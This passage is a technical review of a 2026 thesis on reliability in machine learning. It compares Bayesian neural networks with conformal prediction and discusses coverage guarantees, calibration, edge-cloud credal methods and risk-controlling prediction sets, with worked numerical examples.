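Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for training, which makes the prediction sets larger. Cohen and colleagues therefore also tried cross-validation, which trains several models, each with a different part of the data left out. This gave smaller sets in both tasks, and six models were enough to see the benefit in the second. The guaranteed coverage is lower, only $1-2\alpha$ (80% here) when one example is left out at a time, although the measured coverage was above 90%.

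The third task, predicting the strength of a received radio signal over time, used an online version of the method that does not assume exchangeability and adjusts the width of its prediction interval after every observation. With the paper's settings, the parameter that controls the width rises by 0.027 after a miss and falls by 0.003 after a hit, so one miss offsets nine hits and long-run coverage approaches 90% for any sequence. On two sets of measurements, the intervals were about 8% wider than uncorrected ones, which fell short of the 90% target. The guarantee covers only the long-run share of hits, so misses can still cluster in a difficult period.

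### "Empirical" and "certified" reliability

Huang organises the 2026 thesis around the contrast between "empirical" and "certified" reliability. Bayesian learning, including CA-BNN, is a best-effort approach with empirical reliability, meaning that its calibration may improve in tests but is not guaranteed. Conformal prediction has certified reliability because a theorem guarantees its coverage for any model and any data distribution.

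| | Exact Bayesian posterior | CA-BNN | Split conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Calibrated confidence, on average over the assumed prior and model | None | Coverage at or above the target, on average over inputs and held-out sets |
| Main assumption | The prior and likelihood are correct | The penalty's effect carries over to new data | Held-out and test data are exchangeable |
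| Extra labelled data | None | Some, to choose $\lambda$ well | A held-out set |
| Computing cost | Prohibitive for most networks | Training from scratch, then several networks per prediction | One pass over the held-out set, with no retraining |
| Typical failure | Overconfidence when the model is wrong | Miscalibration that training data do not reveal | Sets too large to use, or lost coverage after a shift |

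The labels slightly overstate the difference, since exact Bayesian inference also has a theorem. The two theorems differ in how plausible their conditions are. A designer can often make held-out and test data exchangeable, as the conformal guarantee requires, by sampling both at random from the same source. The Bayesian theorem requires the model to contain the true distribution, and nobody can ensure that for a small network.

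Conformal prediction guarantees the coverage of a set but doesn't change the model's confidence. In the coin example, the model's confidence is still 0.95 after the conformal step. Coverage of 90% also doesn't mean that single-label sets are right 90% of the time. If half the sets in a two-label task contain both labels, those sets are always right, so the other half need to be right only 80% of the time.

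*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that prediction sets are the optimal way to convey uncertainty to a risk-averse decision-maker. Someone who instead judges an action by its average outcome still needs a calibrated probability.

Coverage is also marginal, meaning it averages over all inputs. Huang gives the example of a model whose sets cover 99% of easy inputs and 50% of hard ones. Its average coverage stays above 90% as long as no more than about 18% of inputs are hard. Per-input coverage would rule this out, but no method can guarantee it for every distribution without producing uninformative sets. Partial remedies include a separate guarantee for each predefined group and thresholds that give more weight to held-out examples near the new input.

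Even the average guarantee can fail when the data change. A threshold computed on clean CIFAR-10 photographs has no guaranteed coverage on noisy and blurred ones, on which the sampled posterior of Izmailov and colleagues performed badly. "Certified" reliability therefore depends on an assumption about future data, as Bayesian reliability does.

### Whether poor calibration makes the sets uninformative

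Huang argues that poor calibration raises the threshold and so produces large, uninformative prediction sets. This is not always true, because the scores of wrong labels can rise along with the threshold. Temperature scaling provides a way to test the argument, because it can change a model's ECE without changing its decisions.

With two labels, let $m$ be the amount by which the network's raw output for a label exceeds its output for the other label. After scaling by a temperature $T$, the log-loss score of that label is

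$$s=\log\bigl(1+e^{-m/T}\bigr).$$

This score falls as $m$ rises for every temperature $T$, so all temperatures rank the input-label pairs in the same order. The same held-out example therefore sets the threshold, and the same labels pass it. In the coin example, a temperature of about 3.5 lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.70 and the ECE from 0.25 to zero, but the conformal sets do not change.

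With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change the prediction sets. Suppose two labels tie on one input and the third has almost no chance, so each of the leading two has a probability of 0.50 at any moderate temperature. On another input, the leading label's raw output is one unit above both of its rivals, which gives it a probability of 0.58 at a temperature of 1 and 0.45 at a temperature of 2. Its score therefore moves from above those of the tied labels to below them, and some labels may enter or leave their sets.

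Prediction sets stay small when the score ranks true labels ahead of false ones across all inputs. A weak model usually fails at this, so Huang's concern about small models is justified. Good calibration and good ranking can occur together, but one doesn't ensure the other.

The same point applies to the wireless results, where Bayesian scores produced smaller prediction sets. Better ranking explains this more directly than better calibration, which Cohen and colleagues took the smaller sets to confirm. Averaging several networks lowers confidence most where they disagree, which can reorder the scores even with two labels.

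### Bayesian scores with conformal thresholds

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to use the Bayesian ensemble's prediction in the conformal score and set the threshold using held-out data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that, under certain technical assumptions, the resulting sets have the lowest Bayes risk of all sets with the required coverage. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes how the conformal step secures coverage even when the Bayesian model is misspecified, while the Bayesian model makes the sets smaller and better adapted to the data. A misspecified model therefore makes the sets larger without reducing their coverage.

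Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data. For each candidate label, it adds the new input with that label to the dataset, updates the posterior, and checks whether the new pair fits about as well as the others. Recomputing the posterior for every candidate would be slow, so *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) draws one set of parameter samples and reweights them for each candidate, giving more weight to samples that assign the candidate label a high probability.

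*CBMA* (2025) extends conformalized Bayesian prediction to averages over several Bayesian models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation* (2026) adapts the same method to estimating how closely one quantum state matches another. Its stated motive, which Simeone's work shares, is that Bayesian confidence is unreliable when the model is wrong.

Some combinations of conformal and Bayesian methods do not protect against a wrong model. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025) applies the conformal procedure to samples from the posterior. The resulting region contains, on average, at least the chosen share of the posterior's probability, but this does not guarantee that the posterior matches the world. In the coin example, a region containing only hypothesis A would satisfy the guarantee.

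### Guarantees relative to a larger model

Two of the group's own methods also give guarantees relative to a reference, which is a large model running in the cloud. *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the large model to correct a small model on a device at the edge of the network. The method runs both models on unlabelled inputs, measures the divergence between their predictions, and uses the conformal rule to turn these divergences into a threshold. For a new input, the small model's output becomes a credal set, which contains all the probability distributions within that threshold of its prediction. With a 90% target, the set contains the large model's prediction at least 90% of the time, and the device no longer needs access to the large model.

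To get a single prediction from the set, the method finds the lowest and highest probability of each label and moves the same fraction of the way up every range, choosing the fraction that makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the ranges for three labels are 0.50 to 0.90, 0.05 to 0.30 and 0.02 to 0.20, the fraction is about 0.52 and the probabilities are 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11.

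On three classes of CIFAR-10, the large model had an accuracy of 95.6% and the small ones between 70% and 90%. The credal sets contained the large model's prediction close to the target 90% of the time throughout, and they were smaller for more accurate small models. With suitable settings, the single predictions had an ECE about 4% below the small model's and 3% below that of the Laplace approximation, a Bayesian method that takes little computation and fits a Gaussian around the trained weights. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, the reductions were about 5% and 2%. All four reductions are presumably in percentage points.

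The theorem's guarantee applies to the credal set but not to the single prediction, so these improvements are "empirical" in Huang's sense. If the large model is overconfident, the set is built to contain an overconfident prediction. In the SNLI experiment, only the large model had temperature scaling. Scaling the small model directly might have produced much of the same improvement, and fitting its temperature to the large model's outputs would not have required labels either.

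*Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that sends inputs to the cloud when they are too hard for a small model even after correction. The small model's prediction set is acceptable if the cloud model gives its labels a total probability of at least, for example, 80%. The method uses data on which both models have run to decide which new inputs can stay on the device, so that on average a chosen share of the sets produced there are acceptable. In tests on images and question answering, the cascade met its targets while sending far fewer inputs to the cloud, with modestly larger sets. The criterion applies to each input separately, which ordinary conformal prediction cannot offer. This is possible only because the cloud model's probabilities are used in place of the unknown true ones, and the paper explicitly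 makes no claim about coverage of the true label.

### Guarantees for one held-out set

The conformal guarantee averages over held-out sets as well as inputs, but a designer has only one held-out set. With 99 held-out examples, a 90% target and no tied scores, coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points across held-out sets. Risk-controlling prediction sets address this by limiting the probability that the held-out set leads to an excessive error rate.

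Huang, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, extend this approach to the worst cases. They tested it on marking the pixels of polyps (growths in the bowel) in medical images, where the loss was the share of polyp pixels that the set missed. They required the average loss on the worst 10% of images to be at most 0.2, with a probability of at least 0.8 over the choice of held-out data. Their method computes an upper confidence bound on this tail risk and picks the smallest sets that keep the bound within the limit.

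Over 1,000 random splits, an earlier method, which controls the tail risk only on average, met the limit 65% of the time, and the new method met it 83% of the time. For a second measure, which gives exponentially more weight to large losses, the figures were 58% and 93%. The new method raised the median size of the marked region from 7.98 to 8.45 times the size of the polyp for the first measure, and from 1.74 to 2.74 times for the second. A region eight times the size of the polyp may be of little use to a doctor, so certifying a limit on the worst cases can make the result much less useful.

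Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, obtain a similar guarantee by Bayesian reasoning. They place the uncertainty on the distribution of losses instead of the network's weights. Let $\ell_{(1)}\le\dots\le\ell_{(n)}$ be the sorted losses on held-out data, and let $\ell_{(n+1)}=B$ be the largest possible loss. Their upper bound on the expected loss is the random quantity

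$$L^+=\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}U_i\,\ell_{(i)},$$

where the weights $U_i$ are non-negative, add up to 1 and are uniformly distributed over all such combinations. The bound holds for every prior over loss distributions that is consistent with the data, so a badly chosen prior cannot invalidate it. Requiring the mean of $L^+$ to be at most $\alpha$ gives back the usual conformal rule. Snell and Griffiths instead require $L^+$ to be at most $\alpha$ with a probability of 95%.

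In a simulation with ten held-out examples, the usual rule exceeded the permitted risk in 20.92% of 10,000 trials and the proposed rule in 0.11%. On MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with several labels each, the usual rule exceeded the limit in 43.76% of trials and the proposed rule in 5.11%, while the average set grew only from 2.93 to 3.04 labels. A standard risk-controlling method never exceeded the limit on MS-COCO, but its sets averaged 3.57 labels.

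In the coin example, with 30 misses in 99 held-out examples, this calculation gives a probability of about 97% that the one-label sets meet the 60% target. Like the conformal guarantee, it fails if the test data come from a different distribution than the held-out data.
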